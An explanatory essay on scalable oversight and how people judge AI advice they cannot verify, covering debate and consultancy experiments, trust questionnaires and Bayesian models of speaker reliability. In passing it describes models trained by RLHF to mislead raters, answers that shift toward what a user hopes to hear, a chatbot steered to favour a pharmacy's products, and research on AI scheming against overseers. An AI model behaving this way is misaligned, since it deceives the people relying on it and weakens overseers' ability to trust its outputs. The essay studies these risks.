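# How evaluators judge AI-written arguments they cannot check

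## Judging an argument whose claims cannot be checked

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones. Readers must decide whether to accept the conclusion, often without being able to check the factual claims. Psychologists study this as advice-taking, and computer scientists study it as trust in automation. AI safety researchers treat it as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task.

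Suppose a woman has taken verapamil for her blood pressure for years, and her doctor has now prescribed Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19. She asks a chatbot whether she can take them together. It replies with several tidy paragraphs on what each drug does and how the body clears it, and concludes that she can take both, on the grounds that nobody has reported an interaction. The reply cites articles she could not understand. The pharmacy has closed and her doctor is not answering, but she has to decide tonight whether to take the first tablet.

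The woman is invented, but an early version of ChatGPT did make this error. When researchers asked it this question, it indicated that no interactions had been reported, according to PR Newswire's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*. In fact, the combination can lower blood pressure too far. That answer is old and is weak evidence of how often current systems go wrong, but the underlying problem remains. Models produce text from statistical patterns and do not routinely check it against authoritative sources, so a fluent answer may be inaccurate or unsupported, according to the review *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology*.

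The woman is the judge, a role that an AI model can also fill. The chatbot is the advisor, and its statement about interactions is an uncheckable claim, which she cannot compare with the facts. She can still ask whether the reasons would support the conclusion if they were true, and in this case they largely would. Beyond that, she has her impression of whether the advisor knows the subject, is frank about its doubts and cares what happens to her.

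Her position is an ordinary one. About one-third of adults use AI for health advice, according to a KFF poll cited in HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice*, and most people who consult chatbots are not experts in what they ask about, as researchers quoted in CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* observe. That is hardly surprising. People turn to these systems mostly for things they do not already know, which leaves them badly placed to notice mistakes, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) remark in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

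### Four reasons a claim may be uncheckable

Sometimes the judge lacks the knowledge to check an argument. Even with the full prescribing information for both drugs, the woman might not see which line matters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by this sort of difficulty. People can do the easiest tasks themselves. They cannot do some harder ones, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even when it comes with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle.

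A judge may also be able to assess the evidence but have no access to it, as when only the advisor has read a contract, a patient's file or a trial report. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a coin flip whose result is never revealed, where two parties cannot usefully debate whether the coin landed heads. Quotations help if the judge can confirm that they are genuine, but the advisor still chooses what to quote.

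A judge who has the skill and the documents to check an argument may still lack the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference organiser who receives a schedule and an assurance that it contains no conflicts. The organiser can easily compare two entries but may not have time to compare them all. If the schedule must satisfy J requirements, testing one at random has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a faulty schedule. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, an organiser who tests ten different ones at random has a one in twenty chance of finding the fault.

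Other claims cannot be checked because nobody yet knows whether they are true. Two drugs may be so new that no one has studied them together. A pharmacist could make up for an evaluator's missing knowledge, access and time in one phone call, but could not report an interaction that nobody has looked for. Forecasts cannot be checked until the date they concern, and Jones and colleagues add historical, interpersonal and political questions that no evidence ever decisively settles.

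A judge can ask the advisor to explain its answer. The explanation might not describe how the model reached that answer, as Zhang and colleagues note, and it adds claims that the judge must check or take on trust. It is more useful when it breaks the conclusion into pieces small enough to test, as with the entries in the schedule.

### Advice, rating and debate

The woman with the two drugs is taking everyday AI advice, in which one person asks one system a question and then decides whether to act on the answer. Nobody has told the system which conclusion to defend. She bears the consequences, but she may never find out whether the advice was good. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive late, and that a failed job application has too many possible causes for anyone to confidently blame the advisor.

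Other judges rate answers so that developers can train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers. Developers usually fit a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first until its answers earn high predicted approval. A rater's error can therefore affect many answers besides the one being rated. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the procedure trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Researchers can look for this only by measuring approval and correctness separately, as the experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) do.

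Researchers designed the remaining setting for such judges. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues set it up as a zero-sum game in which both systems see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In consultancy, a single system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it before deciding.

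The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' conjecture that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Their example is a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge, who knew none of this at the start, does not have to survey every destination and only has to rule on the point where the exchange stops. Whether real judges can do this has to be tested by experiment.

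Consultancy was introduced as the comparison. Michael and colleagues assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, as a deliberately harsh stand-in for a model that has learned to please raters who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also uses an open version, closer to daily life, in which the system chooses the answer it will defend. Zhang and colleagues observe that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy. However, the chance that the advisor is wrong may be very different, and the suspicion that suits a consultant who is wrong half the time would be excessive towards one who is wrong one time in fifty.

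### How experimenters score a judge

To tell whether a judge decided well, experimenters need to know the right answer and withhold it from the judge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a general design for this called sandwiching, which they take from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model is more capable than the participants but less capable than a group of experts. Participants work with the model and may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they assess the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without help from clinicians or medical texts, and clinicians would then assess the advice. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with a stored answer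 key, a common shortcut in this research.

Researchers can create the gap by hiding a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations as verbatim, but length limits meant that a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. General knowledge helped the judge little because the stories were fiction. The questions came from a set chosen for difficulty. Most readers with 45 seconds got them wrong, and every reader with unlimited time got them right. Bowman and colleagues let participants open the story but gave them only five minutes for about 5,000 words, which simulates having access to a text but too little time to read it properly.

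Hiding a text from the judge imitates only one kind of disadvantage. People may also fall behind AI systems in reasoning and general knowledge, so Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic problems in which judge and advisor see the same material. Puzzles with known solutions serve the same purpose with human judges. Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and told participants not to look anything up. Participants could see the whole problem but often had no reliable way to solve it.

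Obscure facts are a third source of material. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy constrained an existing market, and the false one is that it amounted to exploratory research.

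The method fails if judges could have answered unaided, so experimenters test for that. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before showing any argument. Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and had them answer without help. On the hidden-text tasks, the judges also answered with the whole article. These two conditions give a floor and an approximate ceiling for the judges' performance. Bowman and colleagues excluded two participants who did far better alone than the rest, because results from people who already know the answers can't show how well people do without that knowledge.

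The simplest score is the share of right answers. Asking for probabilities yields more, because it separates a lucky guess from a confident judgment. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stays at 50% receives −1 before the deduction for length. One who gives the right answer 90% receives about −0.15, and one who gives it only 10% receives about −3.3. Confident error costs a great deal, and judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

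Accuracy alone can also overstate a judge's skill. A judge who believes whatever the advisor chooses to argue will be exactly as accurate as the advisor, without contributing anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) therefore proposes comparing how much the advisor gains by arguing for the true answer with how much it gains by arguing for the false one. With a judge who believes everything, the difference is zero, so the advisor has no reason to argue for the true answer.

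All these designs leave out questions to which no one has the answer, because every item needs an answer key. Some person or text has already settled each question, usually with two options and one clearly right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a kind of task that has no such key: deciding how relevant a given experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming against its overseers. Dividing such a task into smaller ones helps if the parts are easier to judge, but experts are likely to still disagree about some parts. Bowman and colleagues hope that techniques shown to work where experts can check the result will justify confidence where they cannot. Experiments that withhold known answers from evaluators cannot test the last step of that extrapolation.

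### Trust and reliance

The woman might take both tablets without trusting the chatbot. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with survey scales, while reliance is behaviour, meaning how far her answer or action changes with the advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, credits this distinction to the automation researchers Lee and See. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that someone may think poorly of a system but depend on it because there is nobody else to ask. Someone who rates a system highly may also overrule it on a point they feel sure about.

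Agreement alone does not show reliance, because a judge might have given the same answer without the advice. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore collect a first answer, present the advice and then ask again. Jones and colleagues followed this order, recording whether participants ended on the advisor's answer and how far their confidence had moved. They also allowed for people who change their minds by chance. If c is a participant's first confidence, from 0 for entirely unsure to 1 for certain, they put the chance of a random switch to the other answer at (1 − c)/2. For someone who starts at 0.2 that is 40%, so a switch by that person is weak evidence that the advisor persuaded them. Participants rated how likeable the advisor was, and how likely they would be to follow it in real life, only at the end.

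Whether more reliance is better depends on whether the advice is right. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis reserve "appropriate reliance" for judges who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. A person who accepts everything from an advisor that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without having told right advice from wrong.

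Researchers need to measure both trust and reliance. Trust ratings record the impression an advisor made but not whether it changed a decision. Reliance shows that a decision changed, though the cause may have been the advisor's manner, the argument, or mere doubt about the first answer. In training on human feedback, attitude and action are nearly the same because the rater's score directly shapes the model, even if the rater would never have acted on the advice.

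## Competence, integrity and goodwill as three separate judgments

Suppose a pharmacist, rather than a chatbot, had told the woman that she could take both tablets. He might not know about the interaction, he might know about it and want the sale, or he might half remember a warning and not care enough to look it up. She would hear the same answer in each case, but a second opinion would not always help her. A better-trained colleague would correct the pharmacist who didn't know, but a colleague on the same commission might repeat the lie.

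In the *Rhetoric*, a treatise on public speaking from the fourth century BC, Aristotle traces bad advice to much the same causes (Book II, chapter 1). Some speakers hold a false opinion because they lack good sense. Others hold a true opinion but are too wicked to say what they think. Still others are sensible and upright but not well disposed to their hearers, and so may not recommend the course they know to be best. He concludes that a speaker who seems to have good sense (*phronesis*), good character (*arete*) and goodwill (*eunoia*) will inspire trust, apart from any proof he offers. Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues (2026) translate the Greek terms as practical wisdom, virtue and goodwill towards the audience in *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations of Social Media*.

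Aristotle overstates when he adds that these are the only possible cases, because misleading evidence can give a sensible, upright and friendly advisor a false opinion. His list is better read as a set of questions about the speaker. Competence is the ability to get the answer right. Integrity is the disposition to say what one believes and disclose what counts against it, so an advisor who says only true things but hides the one unfavourable trial falls short. Goodwill is concern for the listener's interests.

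Aristotle was also advising speakers on how to make their character "look right". A speaker can learn to give that impression without having the qualities, so apparent character and real character need separate names.

### How later schemes divide the parts

In 1953, the Yale psychologists Hovland, Janis and Kelley considered only two qualities in a speaker, expertise and trustworthiness. According to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), they assessed trustworthiness by the speaker's motive to lie. This measure doesn't separate integrity from goodwill, and it depends on the speaker's circumstances rather than character. A scrupulous salesman would therefore seem less trustworthy than a dishonest person with nothing to gain from a lie.

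Mayer and colleagues, writing about managers and co-workers, separated the parts again. The accounts of trust they reviewed listed from one to ten characteristics, and they argued that ability, benevolence and integrity account for most of what makes someone trustworthy. Ability is a set of skills that gives someone influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any selfish profit motive, and it implies some particular attachment to the truster. Integrity means adhering to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A businessman who follows a rule of putting profit above everything else is consistent, but most people would not say he has integrity.

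Integrity in this sense is broader than honesty and depends partly on who is judging. Two people could agree that an advisor never lies and still disagree about her integrity because only one of them accepts her principles.

Communication researchers had meanwhile left goodwill out of their measures. Their first questionnaire with more than one dimension, from 1966, covered only competence and trustworthiness. McCroskey and Teven restored goodwill in 1999, and *Source Credibility Measures*, which reproduces their questionnaire, explains the statistical reason it had been missing. Factor analysis groups together questions whose answers vary together. Earlier researchers had used a version that forces the groups to be uncorrelated. People who think a speaker is honest usually think he is caring as well, so that version tends to merge the questions about trustworthiness and goodwill into one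 group. McCroskey and Teven used a version that lets the groups correlate, and the goodwill questions formed a separate group.

The most recent of these schemes deals directly with claims that the judge cannot check. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) asked how people decide whether to defer to a scientist they know only from an online text. They distinguished expertise, integrity and benevolence in a questionnaire called the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory. They also objected that older credibility scales measure what makes a source persuasive, when someone who consults an expert wants to avoid being persuaded too easily.

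All these schemes include competence and define it similarly, but they draw the line between integrity and goodwill in different places. The adjectives "moral" and "ethical" count towards trustworthiness in McCroskey and Teven's questionnaire and towards benevolence in the Muenster inventory. McCroskey and Teven's respondents also judge goodwill by whether the person "cares about me", whereas benevolence in the Muenster inventory extends to other people and to society. A vaccine researcher who is devoted to public health but has no interest in any individual reader would score well on the Muenster scale and badly on McCroskey and Teven's. Studies that report findings about "benevolence" or "trustworthiness" may therefore be measuring different things.

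### Advisors who have one quality without another

Someone who knows that two drugs interact can still lie and say that they do not. Her knowledge makes the lie more dangerous, because she can supply plausible details and prepare for obvious questions. Proof of her expertise should not reassure anyone with reason to doubt her honesty. As Mayer and colleagues say of a knowledgeable mentor, ability shows only that the mentor could help.

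An honest but incompetent person passes on mistakes he sincerely believes. Mayer and colleagues imagine a well-meaning mentor who damages the career he is trying to advance because he does not know who in the company should be told what. Honesty offers some protection, since an honest person who knows he is guessing will say so. But it offers none if he does not realize how little he knows, because he will then sound as sure as an expert while saying what he believes.

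An advisor who misleads out of kindness is harder to classify. A doctor may tell a frightened patient that the outlook is better than it is, with nothing to gain from it herself. Her benevolence is her motive to lie, whereas Mayer and colleagues suppose that benevolence weakens that motive. One could reply that she lacks real goodwill, because the patient needs the facts to make decisions. That is often right, and it is the reason to define goodwill by the listener's interests rather than their comfort. But a patient with no decisions left may be better off not knowing. The doctor would then have goodwill but lack integrity, so the two qualities remain distinct even under this stricter definition.

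An advisor can also be accurate and indifferent. A printed table of drug interactions has no concern for anyone, yet it would have served the woman better than the chatbot did, because she had a precise question that the table covers. But she would not have learned from it that her symptoms called for a doctor, or that she should have asked about a third medicine she also takes. Indifference does the most harm when the listener does not know what to ask, which is common when people consult an expert.

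Mayer and colleagues leave open whether people will trust someone who is competent and cares about them but lacks integrity. For example, a capable manager deals dishonestly with others but has grown attached to one employee, and repeatedly finds her resources at other people's expense. She has good evidence that he is on her side, but also reason to wonder how long that will last. Mayer and colleagues think whether she trusts him will depend partly on how trusting she is by temperament.

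### How questionnaires measure the parts

Researchers measure these impressions by having people rate a speaker on short statements or pairs of opposite adjectives. McCroskey and Teven's version has 18 pairs, each rated on a seven-point scale. Six pairs measure competence (such as "inexpert" to "expert"), six measure trustworthiness ("phony" to "genuine"), and six measure goodwill ("self-centered" to "not self-centered"). The instructions warn against adding the three totals together, because they measure different things.

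Workplace studies more often use full statements. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) reproduces a widely used set. An ability item reads "I feel very confident about [the trustee's] skills", and a benevolence item reads "[The trustee] really looks out for what is important to me". One integrity item is about whether the person keeps their word, and another reads "I like [the trustee's] values". That last item follows from Mayer and colleagues' definition, but an advisor could raise their integrity score by echoing the listener's values, without being any more truthful.

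Hendriks and colleagues had 237 people read an invented blog post, in which a scientist described his own experiment on a drug meant to improve mental performance, and rate the author on 18 adjective pairs. After a second round with 345 students, 14 pairs remained. Six concern expertise (competent, intelligent, well educated, professional, experienced, qualified), four concern integrity (sincere, honest, just, fair) and four concern benevolence (moral, ethical, responsible, considerate).

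The discarded pairs included "reliable" and "helpful", two words common in talk about AI assistants. Neither picked out a single quality in these studies. "Reliable" was dropped because it belonged to two groups at once. "Helpful" sounds like a mark of goodwill, but it grouped with expertise in the first round and failed a statistical check in the second.

To test whether people can use the scales separately, Hendriks and colleagues gave 137 participants a short text on neurology and six descriptions of possible authors. Each description varied only one quality. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is more favourable.

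| Description of the author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student after three semesters | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Internationally recognised professor of neurology | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Neurologist reported to have withheld contrary findings | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Neurologist in a group pledged to publish all its data | 5.90 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Neurologist accused of releasing an under-tested drug for profit | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
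| Neurologist who wants his research to help patients | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

Participants distinguished expertise from character. They rated the professor 2.57 points higher than the student for expertise, but only 0.37 points higher for integrity. They barely distinguished between the two sides of character, integrity and benevolence. The neurologist who withheld findings scored almost as badly for benevolence as for integrity, although his description included nothing about how he treated anyone.

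Some researchers do not distinguish between competence, integrity and goodwill. Gajewska and colleagues used software to label social media sentences as supporting someone's character, attacking it or doing neither, because more detailed labels tend to be less reliable. One of their examples of an attack compares watching CNN to eating junk food out of a bin. The label does not show whether the writer thinks CNN is ignorant, dishonest or contemptuous of its viewers.

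### Why ratings of the three rise and fall together

In the second Muenster study, expertise correlated with integrity at .63 and with benevolence at .52. Integrity correlated with benevolence at .71, which means the two ratings shared about half their variation (.71 squared). When Hendriks and colleagues held integrity constant, the correlation between expertise and benevolence fell to .18, so people who rated the author as expert rated him as kind mainly when they also thought him honest.

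Part of this is probably the halo effect, in which a general impression or one striking quality affects the ratings of everything else. The effect seems stronger in one direction. In the table, bad character lowered the neurologists' expertise ratings by more than a point, while inexperience barely changed the student's integrity rating. A judge who catches an advisor in one dishonest act may therefore also start to doubt the advisor's knowledge, whereas learning that an advisor is a novice seems to do much less to make a judge doubt the advisor's integrity.

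Correlated ratings do not prove that people are making a mistake. The neurologist had hidden results that called his earlier studies into question, which is a fair reason to think less of his work. Releasing a drug without proper safety research breaks professional standards and shows little care for patients, so low ratings for both integrity and benevolence make sense. Hendriks and colleagues acknowledge that describing only one quality may have made the ratings correlate. They suggest that people would separate integrity from benevolence if they read about a scrupulously honest scientist who worked only for his colleagues' admiration.

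The questions also overlap, as the changing position of "ethical" shows, and a single blog post gives raters little evidence. Someone who has formed one impression and has 14 adjectives to rate will probably base many of the ratings on it. Mayer and colleagues expect the three judgments to separate as people get to know each other. In their account, people can judge integrity early on from third-party reports, but they need repeated dealings to judge benevolence.

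Other studies using the Muenster inventory give mixed results. *Pre-service teachers' perceived value of general pedagogical knowledge for practice* reports that the three-part model fitted trainee teachers' ratings of the people who had supposedly written the texts they read. *No harm in being self-corrective*, a study of how the public sees researchers who criticise their own work, combined integrity and benevolence into one scale. Ratings on this scale were highly consistent, with a reliability coefficient of .95 out of a possible 1.

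The overlap makes it hard to tell which quality earns trust. In Colquitt and colleagues' meta-analysis of 132 samples of people in work settings, ability, benevolence and integrity each correlated with trust at between .62 and .67 after correction for measurement error. In a single model that included all three and people's general readiness to trust, the coefficients were .39 for ability, .26 for benevolence and .15 for integrity. The other ratings already predicted most of what the integrity ratings could, so the low coefficient for integrity does not show that honesty hardly matters to people. Each of the three still predicted some trust that the others did not, which would be unlikely if all three ratings only measured how much people liked someone.

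### Whether an AI system can have integrity or goodwill

Of the three judgments, competence carries over to machines most easily, though some of the usual signs of it do not. A person's career suggests what they are likely to know, so few patients would ask a neurologist about a tenancy agreement. A chatbot will answer medical and legal questions in the same even prose. Words such as "experienced" and "qualified" imply a working life that a language model has not had. Someone asking a chatbot about drug interactions needs to know how often it is right about them, and its success with other subjects is at best a rough guide to that.

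Integrity is harder to judge, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. The equivalent in a language model would be representing the right answer internally but writing something different. If the model has no information about the drug interaction, its false reassurance is a failure of competence, however smoothly it reads. If it answers correctly when a user asks neutrally, but gives the opposite answer when the user mentions hoping to take both drugs, that is some evidence that what it says differs from what it represents. The evidence is not conclusive, because the user's hope might have changed the model's estimate and not just its report.

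Experimenters sometimes deliberately assign a model the wrong answer to argue for, as Kenton and colleagues did with a consultant. The consultant was more like a barrister than a liar, at least where the judge knew about the assignment. A person who reads the same text without knowing about the assignment is like someone hearing a lie, although the model is the same in both cases.

It is not even obvious whose goodwill to judge. A pharmacy chain might run a chatbot on a model that another company developed. The developer may have trained the model to serve users' interests, while the pharmacy may have instructed it to recommend the pharmacy's own products first. If the chatbot steers the woman towards the more expensive tablets, the pharmacy is the one lacking goodwill, but she can see only the recommendation. The developer's good intentions would not guarantee that the model serves users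 either, because training on raters' approval can still reward pleasing people over serving them.

Some people conclude that only reliability applies to machines. On this view, honesty is no more relevant to a chatbot than to a thermometer, and evaluators should ask only how often the chatbot is right about a given kind of question. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust partly supports this view. It covers parties whom the truster perceives "to act and react with volition", and they insist that trust is more than prediction. For example, if a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict his reaction but do not trust him with such news. If a model has no will of its own, people may only be able to predict its behavior. Judging reliability alone also has practical advantages, because researchers can measure error rates and a friendly tone does not change them.

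The usual reply is that people judge the character of machines whether or not they should. Mayer and colleagues' wording allows for this because it refers to what the truster perceives. Researchers also now ask people such questions directly. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), a study of whether a model's supposed nationality affects its influence, participants rated an AI system on an 11-item trust scale. The scale's designers adapted the human qualities for technology by pairing competence with functionality, integrity with reliability and benevolence with helpfulness.

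Participants' answers do not show three separate judgments. Ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, so they shared about 93% of their variation, compared with about half in the Muenster study of a human author. The researchers replaced the three-part model with a two-part one, which had one part for functionality and one for what the scale's designers had called human-like trust. The three-part model had fitted the data about as well, so a good fit is weak evidence that raters distinguish all the parts. People who have to rate a machine's benevolence will also give a number even if they had never considered the question. The result supports the more modest claim that people can form an impression of a machine's character as well as its ability, but may not separate its honesty from its concern for them.

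A better objection to the reliability-only view does not depend on people's feelings. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot is right 95 times in 100, and its five errors all concern the products that make the pharmacy the most money. The overall rate is accurate but would mislead a customer asking about one of those products. A defender of the view can correctly reply that she should use the error rate for questions like hers, and where someone has measured that rate, describing the chatbot's character adds little. But where nobody can check the answers, she has no such rate to use. She then has to ask what might push the errors in one direction, such as an instruction to favour certain products or training that rewarded reassuring answers. These are in effect questions about integrity and goodwill, and she can ask them without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

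## When a speaker's character is good evidence

Asking what might bias an advisor means judging the speaker as well as the argument, which traditional teaching on argument treats as a mistake. Critical thinking textbooks warn against two fallacies in particular. An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim, and an appeal to authority rests a claim on that person's standing. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that, in the tradition behind these warnings, an argument has to stand on its own reasons.

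The rule makes sense when the judge can check everything. A valid proof is still valid if a fraud wrote it, and an organiser who has compared every entry in a schedule doesn't need to judge the person who drew it up. Collins and colleagues place most everyday arguments somewhere between full checking and complete dependence on another person's word. The woman with the two drugs depends almost completely on the chatbot's word. If she ignores its character and accepts what it tells her about interactions, she is in effect treating it as fully reliable.

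An argument's form often doesn't determine its strength. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) compares two arguments from missing evidence. The first is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The second is that a drug is safe because the *Lancet*, a medical journal, has reported 50 studies that found no side effects. The second is much stronger, although both have the same form. The chatbot also argued from missing evidence when it told the woman that nobody had reported an interaction. Its argument is strong only if researchers have looked for one and the chatbot would know and report what they found.

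### How the speaker enters the calculation

Hahn and colleagues use Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. Evidence supports a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. When a judge depends on a speaker, her evidence is the speaker's report, so she has to consider how likely a reliable or an unreliable speaker would be to make it:

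P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same equation, with "false" in place of "true", gives the other half of the ratio. This structure resembles a 2003 model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann. A speaker's reliability helps determine how strong the evidence is, rather than adding a fixed bonus to a good argument.

Suppose a judge thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true and a speaker has a 60% chance of being reliable. A reliable speaker asserts the claim only if it is true, while an unreliable one asserts it whatever the truth. In 100 such cases, the claim is true in 50, and every speaker asserts it. In the other 50, the 30 reliable speakers keep quiet and the 20 unreliable ones assert it anyway. The judge therefore hears the claim 70 times, and it is true in 50 of them, or about 71%. In symbols, if h is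 the prior probability of the claim and r is the probability that the speaker is reliable,

belief after hearing the claim = h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − r)),

which here is 1/(1 + 0.4).

This doubt about the speaker also limits how much stronger evidence can help. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with four strengths of evidence and a speaker who is reliable with probability 0.6. The table uses those strengths with the speaker from the example. Its assumptions are that the evidence always exists if the claim is true, and that an unreliable speaker reports it whether or not it exists.

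| Likelihood ratio of the evidence itself | Belief if the speaker is certainly reliable | Belief if the speaker is reliable with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 9.9 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| About 10 trillion | Almost 1 | 0.71 |

Stronger evidence soon adds little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the speaker has reported it faithfully. A chatbot that cites 50 trials should persuade a judge little more than one that cites five, if an unreliable chatbot could just as easily have cited 50. Collins and colleagues distinguish this problem of transmission from testimony, in which the speaker's endorsement is itself the evidence. A doctor reading a blood test faces a transmission problem if the laboratory sometimes mixes up its samples. A chatbot that summarises medical articles raises both problems, because it may misreport the articles and may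 also draw the wrong conclusions from them.

In the model, a personal attack that shows a speaker is unreliable removes a reason to believe his claim but gives no reason to think it false. If the judge learns that the speaker is certainly unreliable, r becomes 0 and her belief returns to 50%. She can therefore reasonably give little weight to a pharmacist's word that two drugs don't interact if he profits from the sale, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that they must interact because he says they don't.

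That conclusion holds only if the speaker is wrong more often than right. A second model, by Olsson and Angere, allows for such speakers, and Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one car over another counts against the praised car. The experimental consultants described earlier are as likely to defend the false answer as the true one, so the fact that a consultant defends an answer is no evidence for or against it. A judge who knows that answers are assigned this way can learn only from the content of the argument.

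Appeals to authority also vary in strength, and they are weak wherever expertise does little to improve accuracy. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that this is often the case. He cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices, or even than chance, and that they are prone to much the same biases. If he is right about a field, judges should use a low value of r there. Many appeals to authority would then be bad, but the form of argument would not be a fallacy, since his evidence would hardly count against asking an astronomer when the next eclipse is due.

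### Cues that are cheap to imitate

A judge rarely knows whether a speaker is reliable, but she may notice something that reliable speakers do more often. Suppose 80% of reliable speakers use a careful tone, and only 40% of unreliable ones do. The tone alone raises the probability that this speaker is reliable from 0.60 to 0.75:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

When r is 0.75, her belief in the claim after hearing it rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80. She is right to be influenced by the tone, because the claim is true only 60% of the time when speakers assert it without that tone.

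Suppose unreliable speakers learn the tone and use it 80% of the time, as often as reliable ones do. The tone then no longer helps to tell the two groups apart, so r returns to 0.60 and the correct belief to 0.71. A judge who still relies on the old percentages will believe the claim at 0.80. If she meant to take the tablet only when she was at least 75% sure it was safe, she would now take a risk she meant to avoid. If unreliable speakers always used the tone, it would count slightly against the claim, and the correct belief would be 0.69.

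These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Reliable speakers never make mistakes and always assert a true claim.
- Unreliable speakers always assert the claim, and their tone does not vary with whether it is true.
- Speakers are no more likely to be reliable about true claims than about false ones.
- The judge knows all the percentages.

The last two are doubtful for AI advisors. A chatbot may be less reliable about the rare drug combinations that are dangerous, and someone using it at home doesn't know how often accurate and inaccurate answers sound careful. The example shows how a cue loses its value as evidence, but it doesn't measure the value of any real cue.

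The legal scholar Scott Brewer noticed the same problem in courtrooms, where both sides pay for expert witnesses. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, reports his argument that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanour itself. Training on human feedback may similarly reward a careful tone if raters prefer it. A language model can also produce that tone as easily as any other, whereas a human expert may have acquired it through years of being corrected.

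Some cues are harder for an unreliable speaker to produce. If 80% of reliable speakers but only 5% of unreliable ones could pass a test, passing it would raise r to 0.96 and belief in the claim to about the same level. Unlike a careful tone, correctly answering a series of hard questions whose answers the judge later learns might be such a test.

### Judging the source by the claim

Judges can also infer how reliable a source is from how plausible its claim is. Someone who announces that the Earth is flat loses credibility even with listeners who knew nothing about him. In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, an unreliable source decides what to say as if by flipping a coin. Hearing a claim raises the judge's estimate of the source's reliability if she already thought the claim more likely true than not, and lowers it if she thought the claim more likely false. Collins and colleagues found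 that people broadly do this, though the loss of credibility after a surprising claim was clear in only one of their two direct tests.

Suppose the woman thinks there is only a 10% chance that her drugs interact, and a chatbot she considers 60% likely to be reliable warns her that they do. On the coin-flipping assumption, her belief in the interaction should rise to 31%, and her estimate that the chatbot is reliable should fall to 23%. If the chatbot had instead told her something she already thought 90% likely, her estimate that it is reliable should have risen to 73%.

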